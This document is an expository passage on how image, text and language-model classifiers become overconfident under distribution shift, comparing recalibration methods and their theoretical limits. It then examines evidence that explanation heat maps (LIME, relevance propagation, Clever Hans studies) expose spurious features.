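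Recalibration worsened EVA's calibration even on ImageNet-V2, but worsened ConvNeXt's only on ImageNet-A. The ResNet and the Vision Transformer still benefited from recalibration on both sets. Even so, the recalibrated newer models had lower ECEs than the recalibrated older ones under severe shift. A hospital that chose between models by their ECE on source data after recalibration would not see which ones recalibration had made worse calibrated under shift.

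### Medical images

The more favourable behaviour of the newer models may not carry over to hospitals. Hekler and colleagues also adapted four ImageNet-trained models (ResNet, Vision Transformer, ConvNeXt and BEiT) to four medical tasks, using 780 breast ultrasound images, 5,586 chest X-rays of children, 10,015 photographs of skin lesions and 109,309 retinal scans. The two convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers on all four tasks.

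The shift tests used only the skin images, with 15 artificial corruptions at five severities. Some corruptions imitated problems seen in clinics, such as black corners or lettering on the image. The expected calibration error (ECE) rose along with the error rate in all four models, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. ConvNeXt still had the lowest ECE.

ConvNeXt's ECE fell under shift on ImageNet but rose on skin images, so architecture alone can't explain the difference. Hekler and colleagues suspect that training on huge numbers of similar photographs protected the newer models' calibration on ImageNet, but they didn't vary architecture, training data and training method separately, so they couldn't isolate the cause. Their chest X-ray results cover only source data and don't show how a pneumonia classifier would behave at another hospital.

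### Satellite images

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) found large increases in overconfidence on satellite and aerial images. They trained a linear classifier on top of each of 16 image encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers. Eight encoders had learned from satellite or aerial images, seven had learned from ordinary photographs, and one was an untrained baseline. The researchers then added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images. The results below are averages over four datasets.

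| Test images | Accuracy, all 16 encoders | ECE, satellite encoders | ECE, general encoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.84 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Cloud, severity 3 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Cloud, severity 5 | 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Sensor noise, severity 3 | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| Motion blur, severity 3 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Motion blur, severity 5 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 |

The heaviest cloud covers the whole image and may leave little to classify. Low accuracy is then unavoidable, but a classifier could still avoid high confidence by spreading its probabilities evenly over the categories.

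An encoder's calibration on clean images barely predicted its calibration under cloud. At severity 3, the rank correlation between the two was only 0.07, where 1 would mean the same ranking and 0 no relation. Swin-Tiny and Prithvi had nearly equal expected calibration errors (ECEs) on clean images, 0.064 and 0.062, but under cloud of severity 3, Swin-Tiny's was 0.09 and Prithvi's was 0.59. A large ConvNeXt's ECE rose from 0.048 to 0.26, further evidence that this architecture doesn't guarantee good calibration.

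Lehmann and colleagues looked for a cause in the encoders' internal representations. When they corrupted the images, the satellite encoders' representations changed less than those of the general encoders, although they lost just as much information about the correct label. The change may therefore have been too small for the linear classifier to lower its confidence. This would be a different cause of overconfidence from the one in the ReLU theorem, where the input moves far from the training data. The evidence is only a correlation, and one satellite encoder, Panopticon, had a stable representation but the fewest overconfident errors of this kind.

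### Language models used as classifiers

A language model works as a classifier when it has to choose among fixed answers. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama3-8B, a fairly small model, on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions. They then tested it on three other sets. For two of these, they also report the ECE of a copy fine-tuned on that set.

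| Test questions | Accuracy after training on ARC-Easy | ECE after training on ARC-Easy | ECE after training on the same set |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 92.8% | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| SciQ | 92.4% | 6.7% | 6.4% |
| ARC-Challenge | 79.8% | 18.3% | 17.2% |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.1% | 25.4% | – |

Calibration error nearly tripled from ARC-Easy to ARC-Challenge, mostly because the questions were harder rather than because they were unfamiliar. The copy of the model trained on ARC-Challenge did almost as badly on them. On SciQ, where the questions were about as easy for the model as those in ARC-Easy, the calibration error hardly changed.

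Average confidence is at most accuracy plus expected calibration error (ECE), and it equals that sum if the model is overconfident at every confidence level. If that was the case here, the model's average confidence was between 97% and 99% on all four sets, while its accuracy ranged from 72% to 93%. Xie and colleagues also found that calibration was best early in fine-tuning. Further training added little accuracy but made the model much more confident.

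Afrin and Shihab studied language models that judge whether an answer is correct and state a probability. Their main test used eight small models and eight kinds of task, including arithmetic, programming and summarising. They scored the probabilities with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong). Across 448 combinations of judge, source task and target task, the average score was 0.414, worse than the 0.25 a judge would get by always stating 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.125 to 0.875, but each test had only 24 answers, so chance probably accounts for some of the extremes.

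A change in accuracy isn't enough to tell whether calibration has failed. Suppose a classifier gives half of its predictions a score of 0.50 and the other half 0.90, and is right 50% and 90% of the time, respectively. Its accuracy is 70%. If the two rates swap on target data, accuracy stays at 70%, but the expected calibration error (ECE) rises from 0 to 0.40, which a hospital monitoring only the error rate would miss.

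### Confident errors in individual cases

The ECE and the average gap describe a whole set of predictions, but a doctor decides about one patient at a time. Suppose one classifier gives a score of 0.70 to 1,000 predictions, of which 600 are correct. Another gives 0.95 to 500 predictions, of which 425 are correct, and 0.55 to another 500, of which 325 are correct. Both have an ECE of 0.10. The second has an average gap of zero because it is overconfident by 0.10 at the higher score and underconfident by 0.10 at the lower one. Yet it makes 75 errors at a score of 0.95, whereas the first never gives a score above 0.70.

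Even if the score of 0.95 were calibrated, 25 of those 500 predictions would be wrong, and a doctor could allow for that error rate in advance. The other 50 errors are more dangerous because a doctor relying on the score would not expect them.

Confident errors can be common on shifted inputs. Ovadia and colleagues trained networks to recognise ten classes of bacteria from their DNA, then tested them on DNA from those classes mixed with DNA from 60 others. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the predictions with a confidence score of at least 0.9 were correct.

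Lehmann and colleagues counted the corrupted satellite images for which the prediction was wrong, the confidence score was above 0.9 and the internal representation had moved by more than the median amount. These made up 9.9% of the test images on average, about 14% for the satellite encoders and 6% for the general ones. The total share of confident errors could be higher, since the count leaves out images whose representation had moved less.

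Setting aside the 10% of predictions with the lowest scores, as a user might do to avoid errors, made the remaining predictions more accurate on clean images. The gain shrank to about zero as the corruption became stronger, and for a few encoders it turned slightly negative. Part of this decline occurred because low accuracy limits the possible gain. At an accuracy of 0.15, even a score that ranked every error below every correct prediction could raise the accuracy of the remaining predictions only to 0.17, because most of the errors would remain.

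A second measure allows for this by comparing how the confidence scores rank the predictions with an ideal ranking. The shortfall from the ideal grew from 0.038 on clean images to 0.187 on images with severity-3 cloud. The scores had therefore become worse at separating errors from correct predictions, as well as being too high on average.

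## Repairing calibration under shift

A hospital could try to recalibrate overconfident scores instead of showing its doctors heat maps. Recalibration is the main alternative to explanations because, if it worked, an explanation would again be useful only for what it added to a calibrated score. This is difficult under distribution shift because the hospital has to correct the scores before it knows which predictions are wrong.

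### Why one temperature can't serve two hospitals

The usual starting point is temperature scaling, which divides the raw outputs by one number T, the temperature, before the softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

A temperature T above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and one below 1 makes them more extreme. The category with the largest raw output keeps the highest probability, so the predicted label never changes. Developers choose the T that gives the lowest loss on labelled examples that the network has not trained on.

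The pneumonia patient's two raw outputs differ by 2.2, which gives a confidence score of 0.90 when T is 1. In the earlier example, 90% of the predictions with this score were correct on source data, so T should stay at 1 there. On target data only 60% were correct, so the score should be 0.60. The scaled outputs then have to differ by ln(0.60 / 0.40) = 0.405, so T has to be 2.2 / 0.405, or about 5.4.

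At the source hospital, the same temperature would give a score of 0.60 to predictions that are right 90% of the time, raising the ECE from 0 to 0.30. A compromise of T = 2 would give every prediction a score of 0.75, which is 0.15 too low on source data and 0.15 too high on target data. The new hospital could ignore the source patients and use T = 5.4, but it needs target labels to find that value.

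### A comparison of repairs that use no target data

Roschewitz and colleagues at Imperial College London compared ways to keep confidence scores calibrated when developers have no data from the target domain. They trained 420 image classifiers for eight tasks, 240 from random starting weights and 180 from pre-trained networks. Four tasks are medical: finding disease in chest X-rays, grading eye damage from diabetes, rating breast density in mammograms and detecting cancer in tissue slides. The other four use ordinary photographs, including pictures of wild animals from cameras at new locations.

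The shifts are natural ones rather than digital distortions. For example, the researchers trained the chest X-ray classifiers on 129,732 images from one public dataset and tested them on 25,000 from another. For each task, they combined five training methods with ten recalibration methods.

For single classifiers, the best recalibration used images unrelated to the task. The researchers added about one photograph of a texture for every ten labelled source images, then fitted the temperature to the combined set. They labelled each texture as equally likely to belong to every category, so a confident prediction on a texture raised the loss.

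Suppose, for example, that a network makes 100 source predictions at 0.90, of which 90 are correct, and also scores 10 added textures at 0.90. With two categories, each texture counts as half correct. The loss is lowest when the score equals the average, (90 + 5) / 110 = 0.86, which corresponds to a temperature of about 1.2. The gap on target data shrinks from 0.30 to 0.26, but a gap of 0.04 opens on source data. The textures lower the classifier's confidence on all inputs, making it somewhat like the newer networks tested by Hekler and colleagues, which were less confident from the start. This helps only if confidence would otherwise be too high on the target data.

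In the experiments, recalibration with texture images gave the best calibration on shifted data in all eight tasks, whichever training method came before it. The comparison included energy-based scaling, a more elaborate method that gives each image its own temperature. It was designed for shifted data and used textures from the outset. Ordinary temperature scaling did at least as well once it also used textures, so the benefit came from the textures rather than the scaling formula.

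But calibration on source data got worse, as in the calculation. Roschewitz and colleagues found this trade-off in five of the eight tasks, including chest X-rays. The best share of textures also varied by task. They chose 10% after comparing calibration on source and shifted images, which a hospital couldn't do without labels for its own images.

### Lowering confidence only where it is needed

Ideally, a repair would lower only the scores of unreliable predictions. Density-aware calibration tries to do this by measuring, at several layers of the network, how far an image lies from its nearest neighbours among the source images, and adjusting the temperature accordingly. For example, a familiar X-ray could keep its score of 0.90 while an unfamiliar one dropped to 0.60.

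Density-aware calibration helped substantially with mammograms, did little for chest X-rays and two of the photograph tasks, and worsened calibration on shifted tissue slides when combined with certain other methods. It can work only if the network represents unreliable inputs differently from familiar ones. Lehmann and colleagues' satellite encoders often did not meet this condition, since their representations barely changed when clouds hid the ground. A network that relies on a hospital tag could also fail to meet it, because a misleading tag may look just like the tags in the source data.

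An ensemble lowers confidence where its members disagree. If two networks predict pneumonia with a score of 0.90 and a third predicts no pneumonia with the same score, the average probability of pneumonia is (0.90 + 0.90 + 0.10) / 3 = 0.63. Ovadia and colleagues found that ensembles worked best under most distortions, and Roschewitz and colleagues confirmed the advantage for natural shifts, using random groups of three networks. Applying temperature scaling to each network before averaging gave better calibration on shifted data, while applying it to the average worked better on source data.

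Adding textures often made the ensembles' calibration worse on shifted data and even more so on source data, probably because averaging had already lowered the confidence scores and the textures lowered them too far. A developer therefore cannot keep lowering confidence without knowing how large the calibration error is.

Training can also discourage high scores from the start. Label smoothing lowers the target probability for the correct category from 1 to a slightly smaller value, such as 0.975 with two categories. Entropy regularisation rewards the network for spreading its probabilities more evenly. Together they halved the ECE on two of the photograph tasks compared with standard training. Among networks without recalibration, the combination had the lowest ECE in seven of the eight tasks. After recalibration, no training method was consistently better than standard training.

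The starting point of training mattered more. Classifiers fine-tuned from foundation models, which are large networks already trained on broad collections of images, were much better calibrated under shift than classifiers trained from scratch. Size doesn't explain this, since the networks trained from scratch tended to become worse calibrated as they got larger. Recalibration still helped the fine-tuned classifiers, and the best results came from ensembles of them, with temperature scaling applied to each member first.

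### Removing fine detail during training

*Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method meant to improve calibration under shift without giving up calibration on source data. The method is based on the idea that shifts mostly alter fine detail in images, such as texture and noise, and that networks become overconfident by relying on this detail. It therefore removes fine detail from some training images using the technique behind JPEG compression, which splits an image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and rounds off the components that vary fastest.

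This filtering makes the network underconfident on ordinary source images. To prevent that, Zhang and colleagues compute two gradients at each training step. The first, g_main, comes from the classification loss on all the images, and the second, g_cal, from the calibration error on the unfiltered ones. If the gradients conflict, meaning that their dot product is negative, they remove the conflicting part of the first:

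g = g_main − [(g_main · g_cal) / ‖g_cal‖²] g_cal

The resulting step is perpendicular to the calibration gradient, so a small enough step leaves source calibration unchanged to first order.

On CIFAR-10, filtering alone gave an ECE of 11.54% on ordinary images and 9.78% on distorted ones. Adding the gradient correction lowered these to 0.65% and 6.78%, so in this test it avoided the loss of calibration on ordinary images and also improved calibration on distorted ones.

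The evidence from hospitals is less impressive. On tissue slides from a new hospital, the ECE was 12.23% after standard training and 2.36% with the full method. However, the existing loss function that Zhang and colleagues built on reached 2.74% by itself, so the filtering and gradient correction added little. With a small vision transformer, the full method lowered the ECE on these slides from 16.27% to 10.14%, but accuracy also fell from 82.4% to 76.0%.

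The method needs no target images, but it requires a shift that mostly affects fine detail, as a change of stain or scanner may. Removing fine detail would not stop a network from relying on a large hospital tag or on signs that the patient was lying down.

### Using unlabelled images from the target

The new hospital will have many X-rays of its own before it has many confirmed diagnoses. Importance weighting uses these unlabelled images to make the source data resemble the target data. Each labelled source image x receives the weight

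w(x) = P_target(x) / P_source(x)

so images that are more common at the new hospital count for more. *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) proves that the weighted calibration loss on source data equals the calibration loss on target data, provided that P(Y|X) is the same in both.

The classifier in the earlier example scores all its predictions at 0.90 and is right about every ward patient and 80% of emergency patients. Half of the source patients come from each group, but four in five patients at the new hospital are emergency patients. Ward images therefore get a weight of 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, and emergency images a weight of 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6. The weighted accuracy is (0.4 × 1.00 + 1.6 × 0.80) / 2 = 0.84, which equals the accuracy at the new hospital. The hospital could lower the score to 0.84 without collecting any diagnoses of its own.

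In practice the weights are unknown, so *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) estimates them with a second classifier trained to distinguish source inputs from target inputs. If the two sets are the same size and an image is nine times as likely to be from the target as from the source, the image's weight is nine.

The approach also requires overlap, meaning that every kind of image at the new hospital must occur in the source data. If the new hospital treats children and the source hospital didn't, no weight can make up for the missing images. If only one source patient in 100 was an emergency patient, each emergency image would need a weight of 80, and the estimate would depend on a handful of cases. If the new hospital uses a different scanner, so few source images may resemble the new ones that the weights become useless.

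Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, tested two importance-weighting methods on language models that classify reviews as positive or negative. He gradually shifted the test data from one source to another, for instance from business reviews to film reviews. Overall, neither method did better than Platt scaling, which fits a simple curve to labelled source data and uses no target data. Both beat it, however, when a classifier trained on business reviews was tested on film reviews, which was probably the largest shift.

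In a separate test on tabular data, Moreo changed only the share of positive cases. All four specialised methods clearly beat Platt scaling, and the best was one designed for this kind of shift, though it did poorly on the film reviews. A hospital therefore has to know what kind of shift it faces before it can choose a recalibration method.

*Expectation Consistency Loss* replaces importance weighting with a less demanding condition. If P(Y|X) stays the same, a score is as well calibrated on target data as on source data when, at every score s,

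E_source[P(Y|X) | S = s] = E_target[P(Y|X) | S = s]

where S is the score. In other words, patients with a score of 0.90 may look quite different at the two hospitals, as long as they are equally likely, on average, to have the predicted condition. The method penalises differences between the two averages during training. Since the true probabilities are unknown, an extra output layer estimates them from source labels.

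The table gives the ECE of a small network that learned to read digits from two datasets and then read digits from a third.

| Method | Handwriting (MNIST) | Handwriting (USPS) | House numbers (SVHN) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 27.3% | 22.9% | 61.9% |
| Temperature scaling on source data | 27.7% | 22.7% | 61.3% |
| Importance weighting (TransCal) | 26.9% | 21.8% | 63.7% |
| Expectation consistency loss | 8.5% | 8.1% | 21.5% |
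| Calibration with target labels | 0.3% | 1.5% | 1.0% |

Temperature scaling and importance weighting barely reduced the calibration error. The new loss removed about two thirds of it, but an ECE of 21.5% is still too high for a doctor to take the score at face value. Using target labels removed nearly all of the error, so the network was capable of good calibration and lacked only the information in those labels.

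The extra output layer is a weak point because it uses the same internal representation as the classifier. If that representation mostly records the hospital tag, the layer's estimates can be wrong in the same way as the scores they are meant to correct.

### Why no method works for every shift

Better methods would still need assumptions about the shift. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg et al., 2022) proves that labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs determine a classifier's target accuracy only if they also determine P(Y|X) on the target. They generally don't, so no method of estimating accuracy from such data works for every shift.

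In the pneumonia example, suppose half of the source patients have pneumonia, and a cloudy patch appears in the X-rays of 45% of patients with pneumonia and 5% of those without it. A quarter of the source images are then cloudy. The classifier predicts pneumonia for cloudy images with a score of 0.90 and no pneumonia for clear images with a score of 0.63, and both scores match the actual frequencies. At the new hospital, only 9% of the images are cloudy.

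The hospital may be seeing fewer patients with cloudy lungs, while a cloudy image is as likely to indicate pneumonia as before. Or pneumonia may have become rarer, with prevalence falling from 50% to 10%. Both changes would produce the same unlabelled images.

| | Source hospital | New hospital, P(Y\|X) unchanged | New hospital, pneumonia rarer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cloudy images | 25% | 9% | 9% |
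| Accuracy of predictions at 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy of predictions at 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.94 |

The right repair leaves the scores alone in the first case and changes both scores in the second. A method that uses only the images has to treat both cases the same way, so it must be wrong in one.

Garg and colleagues' result about accuracy also applies to calibration. The average score of a perfectly calibrated classifier equals its accuracy, so a method that could calibrate any classifier under any shift could also estimate the classifier's accuracy, which is impossible. Moreo proves this link between calibration and accuracy estimation for classifiers with two categories.

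Researchers have since found similar limits for prediction sets, which are lists of labels that should include the correct one with a chosen probability. *Conformal Calibration Transfer* (2026) shows that without target labels or assumptions about the shift, a method that guarantees 90% coverage must, in the worst case, list at least 90% of all labels on average. For a task with 345 categories, that is about 310 labels. The proof uses a target whose labels are random, which a method can't detect from the inputs. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) likewise concludes that unlabelled inputs can be used to describe a change in the features, but certifying the prediction sets requires labelled target data.

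Calibration methods described as needing no target labels rely on other information instead. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) corrects the scores of networks that classify nodes in a graph, but the correction is only as reliable as its starting estimate of target accuracy. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) learns a correction by comparing a model's predictions with those of a reference model. The comparison can't reveal confident mistakes that both models make.

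### What repair needs and what an explanation needs

Target labels are the safest basis for a repair. In the two-model example, the hospital could use about 20 confirmed diagnoses to tell the reliable model from the unreliable one. But confirmed diagnoses take time to collect, and the hospital may need new ones each time it changes a scanner. Until it has them, it must rely on an assumption about the target that it can't fully check, such as that P(Y|X) is unchanged.

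A doctor can use a heat map without target labels or a record of the source data, but must know which features are relevant. This is consistent with the impossibility result because the doctor's knowledge is itself information about the target. A doctor who rejects a prediction because it is based on a hospital tag is assuming that tags have nothing to do with pneumonia at the new hospital either. That assumption comes from medical knowledge and is much safer than a guess about probability distributions. A program that predicts errors from attributions has to learn the equivalent from examples. The doctor's knowledge doesn't help, however, if the heat map is unfaithful or the doctor misreads it.

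The two approaches also fail in different situations. If pneumonia becomes rarer, the heat map may highlight the same cloudy patch as before, giving the doctor no reason to doubt a score of 0.90 that should be 0.50. A correction for prevalence would fix the score. If all three networks in an ensemble rely on the hospital tag, their scores agree and the average stays at 0.90. A heat map could then show the doctor that the score is unreliable, but not what it should have been.

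## The wolf and husky experiment

The usual evidence that explanations can expose a spurious feature is an experiment from the paper that introduced LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues wanted to know whether people would notice that an image classifier relied on snow, so they built one that did. They trained a simple linear classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using features from an early layer of a ready-made image network. They chose the 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal's colour, position or pose.

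The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions, eight of them correct. The errors were a wolf without snow, which the classifier called a husky, and a husky in snow, which it called a wolf. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered the questions again. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had named snow or the background as a possible feature.

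| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The students who stopped trusting the classifier were right. A rule based on snow classifies eight of these ten photographs correctly, but its accuracy would fall to 50% if snow were equally common behind wolves and huskies.

The errors appeared in testing, before any deployment, because two of the ten test photographs did not fit the training pattern. The paper reports no confidence scores, although this type of classifier produces them. If the classifier relied on snow alone, it would have given the husky in snow about the same score as a wolf in snow, and no one could have detected the error from the score.

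### Missing comparisons

To measure the value of the explanations, the experiment would have needed a group of students who saw confidence scores but no explanations. If the two wrong predictions had scores of 0.55 and the correct ones had scores of 0.95, for example, students might have identified the errors from the scores alone.

The experiment also had no group who saw good explanations of a good model. Since the only model was a bad one, greater suspicion was always the right response. If another 27 students had seen explanations that highlighted the animals' faces, the number who trusted the model might also have fallen from 10 to 3. In that case, the explanations would have made people more suspicious without helping them tell good models from bad ones.

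The rise in students who named snow is better evidence, since general suspicion wouldn't lead anyone to name snow in particular. But the same students looked at the same photographs twice, and some may have noticed more the second time. *Two4Two* (2021) lists the LIME paper among studies that tested explanations on people without a baseline for comparison.

Snow is also easy to see. Twelve students named it without help, and 17 already distrusted the classifier. The students knew that snow isn't part of a wolf, so they had the intuition about relevance that Chen and colleagues consider necessary. A faint pattern left by a scanner would be a much harder test.

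In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) repeated the wolf and husky test with some of the missing controls. They divided 242 people into eight groups. One group saw only predictions, and another saw heat maps that marked eye-catching parts of the picture regardless of the model. The other six groups each saw heat maps from a different attribution method. In each of three rounds, participants studied five examples and then guessed the classifier's output for seven new photographs, shown without heat maps. Half of the examples were misclassified, so being able to tell wolves from huskies did not help participants guess the output.

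After the last round, people who had seen only predictions guessed 62.9% of the outputs correctly, and those with the uninformative heat maps guessed 61.4%. The Grad-CAM group reached 84.1%, and two other methods also helped significantly, with scores of about 78%. Since the uninformative heat maps didn't raise scores, it is unlikely that heat maps help only by making people pay more attention.

None of the six methods helped when Colin and colleagues switched to a network that often confused red foxes with kit foxes. People who saw only predictions guessed 58.8% correctly in the last round, compared with 54.1% for the Grad-CAM group. Colin and colleagues suspect that the heat maps failed because the highlighted parts of the two species look so similar. A heat map can highlight an ear without showing which feature of the ear mattered. In the wolf experiment, people only needed to know that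 the evidence was in the background.

Colin and colleagues didn't test confidence scores either. Their participants also predicted the classifier's output, not whether it was correct, so the results don't directly measure the value of explanations.

### Choosing between two text classifiers

Another experiment in the LIME paper is less famous but closer to the hospital's situation. Ribeiro and colleagues trained two classifiers to tell online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. One learned from the original posts, in which message headers and authors' names revealed the answer. The other learned from a version in which the researchers had removed many of these clues by hand. They then tested both classifiers on web pages about the same subjects.

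| Training data | Accuracy on posts | Accuracy on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original posts | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned posts | 88.6% | 69.0% |

The original classifier was more accurate on the posts but less accurate after the shift to web pages, so anyone who chose by accuracy on the posts would have picked the worse model for web pages. Ribeiro and colleagues recruited people online, 100 for each method of producing explanations, and showed them the words that had mattered most to each classifier in up to six posts. Most picked the classifier that did better on web pages, although they had seen only posts.

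In a follow-up, other participants marked words that the worse classifier should not use, and the researchers retrained it without those words. Each participant took an average of 3.6 minutes per round, and after three rounds the classifiers were more accurate on the web pages. The participants were not experts in machine learning, but they knew that an author's name has little to do with the subject of a post.

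Nobody saw confidence scores in these tests, so the tests don't show whether the scores would have revealed the problem. The tests were also about choosing and repairing a model, which is different from a doctor deciding whether to accept a single prediction.

### The horse classifier and its copyright tag

Ribeiro and colleagues knew about the snow because they had planted it, but researchers studying a horse classifier found a spurious feature that nobody had planted. Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, compared two models on PASCAL VOC 2007, a widely used set of 9,963 photographs in 20 categories. One was a neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model that summarises small local patterns across the image.

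The two models were almost equally good at finding horses. Their average precision, which measures how well a model ranks pictures with horses above pictures without them, was 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier. But the network's heat maps highlighted the horse, while the Fisher vector classifier's highlighted the bottom left corner, where some of the photographs had a copyright tag.

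The heat maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a model's output among the pixels by working backwards through its layers. Each unit j passes its share of the output, Rⱼ, to the units i that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions zᵢⱼ:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) · Rⱼ

If two inputs contribute 3 and 1 to a unit with a share of 0.8, they receive 0.6 and 0.2.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) followed up this discovery in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's reactions. About a fifth of the horse photographs had the tag. When the researchers removed the tag from one photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted it onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the classifier reported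 a horse. Removing the tag made almost no difference to the neural network.

The ordinary test had not exposed the error because the test photographs had the same tags as the training photographs. The error appeared only when the researchers edited the images, which amounts to a small artificial shift. They could not have used confidence scores to detect it, because neither model produced probabilities. Lapuschkin and colleagues describe both models as predicting horses with high confidence, but the figures they give are average precisions, which depend only on how the images are ranked.

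### Finding unexpected features by clustering heat maps

Nobody can inspect thousands of heat maps one by one, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed a way to group them. They compute a heat map for every image in a category, shrink each to a grid of 20 × 20 cells and link it to the heat maps it most resembles. The links form a matrix W, in which an entry is 1 if two heat maps are linked and 0 if they aren't. A diagonal matrix D holds the number of links for each heat map. In the simplest version, the method then computes the eigenvalues of

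L = D − W

The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of completely separate groups. For example, four heat maps that form two linked pairs give the eigenvalues 0, 0, 2 and 2. A weak link of 0.1 between the pairs changes the eigenvalues to about 0, 0.1, 2 and 2.1. The large gap after the second value still indicates two groups.

This produced four groups for the Fisher vector classifier's horse predictions. The heat maps highlighted a horse and rider in one group, hurdles and other riding equipment in another, and the copyright tag in the remaining two, one of upright photographs and the other of wide ones. Neither the photographs nor the neural network's heat maps separated into such groups, so the groups reflected how the Fisher vector classifier used the photographs.

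Clustering didn't require anyone to suspect the tag, but Bach and colleagues had already found it by eye. An error that manual inspection had missed is a better test of the method. The neural network needed square images, so the researchers had filled the space at the edges by repeating the border pixels. In aeroplane photographs this padding was mostly plain blue sky, and clustering revealed that the network used it to recognise aeroplanes. Changing the type of padding strongly affected the network's output.

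A person still has to decide which groups are suspicious, so *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) describes the method as early, partial automation. Clustering is most informative when a model uses a spurious feature for only some images. The snow classifier used the background every time, so its heat maps might not have formed a separate suspicious group.

### Flaws inherited from foundation models

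Developers now often build classifiers on foundation models, which can pass a spurious feature on to every classifier built on them. Many of these models learn without task-specific labels. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024), a preprint later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, examines several such models.

One of their cases was a COVID-19 classifier built on PubMedCLIP, a foundation model for medical images. The researchers pooled X-rays from a large older collection with no COVID-19 cases and a smaller, more varied one that included patients with and without the disease. The classifier's accuracy was 88.6%, averaged over the two categories. It made no errors on the older collection, but in the varied one it misclassified 10 of the 25 test patients without COVID-19 (40%) as having it.

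To trace the problem, Kauffmann and colleagues used a method that explains why a model represents two images as similar. It assigns the similarity to pairs of regions, one in each image. For pairs of COVID-19 X-rays, much of the similarity came from lettering on both images. PubMedCLIP inherited its reliance on text from CLIP, the general image model it builds on, according to *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, an article from the researchers' institute, BIFOLD.

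The errors were present before any shift, but the overall accuracy hid them. Comparing the two collections would have exposed them too, but unlike the explanation method, that would have required knowing where each X-ray came from.

Other tests compared performance before and after a change in the images. Kauffmann and colleagues added a logo to every truck photograph, kept only the fish photographs that included people, and used a smoother method to shrink photographs of factory products. They also tried to repair some models by removing features that responded to text or by blurring the input.

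| Task and model | Original images | Changed images | Changed images, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types of truck, CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 85.0% |
| Types of fish, SimCLR | 82.2% | 78.6% | – |
| Types of fish, Barlow Twins | 83.1% | 75.6% | – |
| Product defects, D2Neighbors | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Product defects, PatchCore | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

The figures for trucks and fish are accuracies, and those for defects are F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that are correct with the share of defects found. A network trained with labels in the usual way lost only 0.6 points on the trucks and 2 on the fish.

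In the factory case, the serious errors appeared only after the shift. D2Neighbors gives each product an anomaly score by comparing it with pictures of flawless ones. Heat maps showed that part of this score came from fine detail in the irrelevant background. The smoother resizing removed that detail and lowered the scores, so the share of defects the model missed rose from 4% to 26%. This failure resembles overconfidence because defective products now scored as more normal, although an anomaly score isn't a confidence score. The main results for the truck, fish and X-ray classifiers cover accuracy, not confidence, so they can't show whether low confidence scores would have given a warning.

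Kauffmann and colleagues present their results as the first of their kind for unsupervised learning, but *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already reported such failures. Every anomaly detector in that study relied on the wrong features in at least some cases.

### Automatic searches

Researchers have since tried to automate the step in which a person decides that a feature is suspicious. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) treats a feature as spurious if a network relies on it heavily for a category but the two rarely occur together. In a network trained on ImageNet, this rule picked out graffiti for freight cars and bird feeders for hummingbirds, both of which earlier researchers had found by human inspection. The search needs no misclassified images, so it could in principle find such a feature before a shift causes errors. But it needs data in which the feature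 and the category appear without each other, so it would not flag snow if every available photograph of a wolf had snow in it.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) has AI agents judge features learned from chest X-rays. They rate each feature from 0, for real evidence of a collapsed lung, to 10, for a clearly spurious cue. Their instructions list chest drains, lettering, image borders and the patient's position as examples of spurious cues. The agents can check far more features than a doctor could, but people still had to supply some of the medical knowledge.

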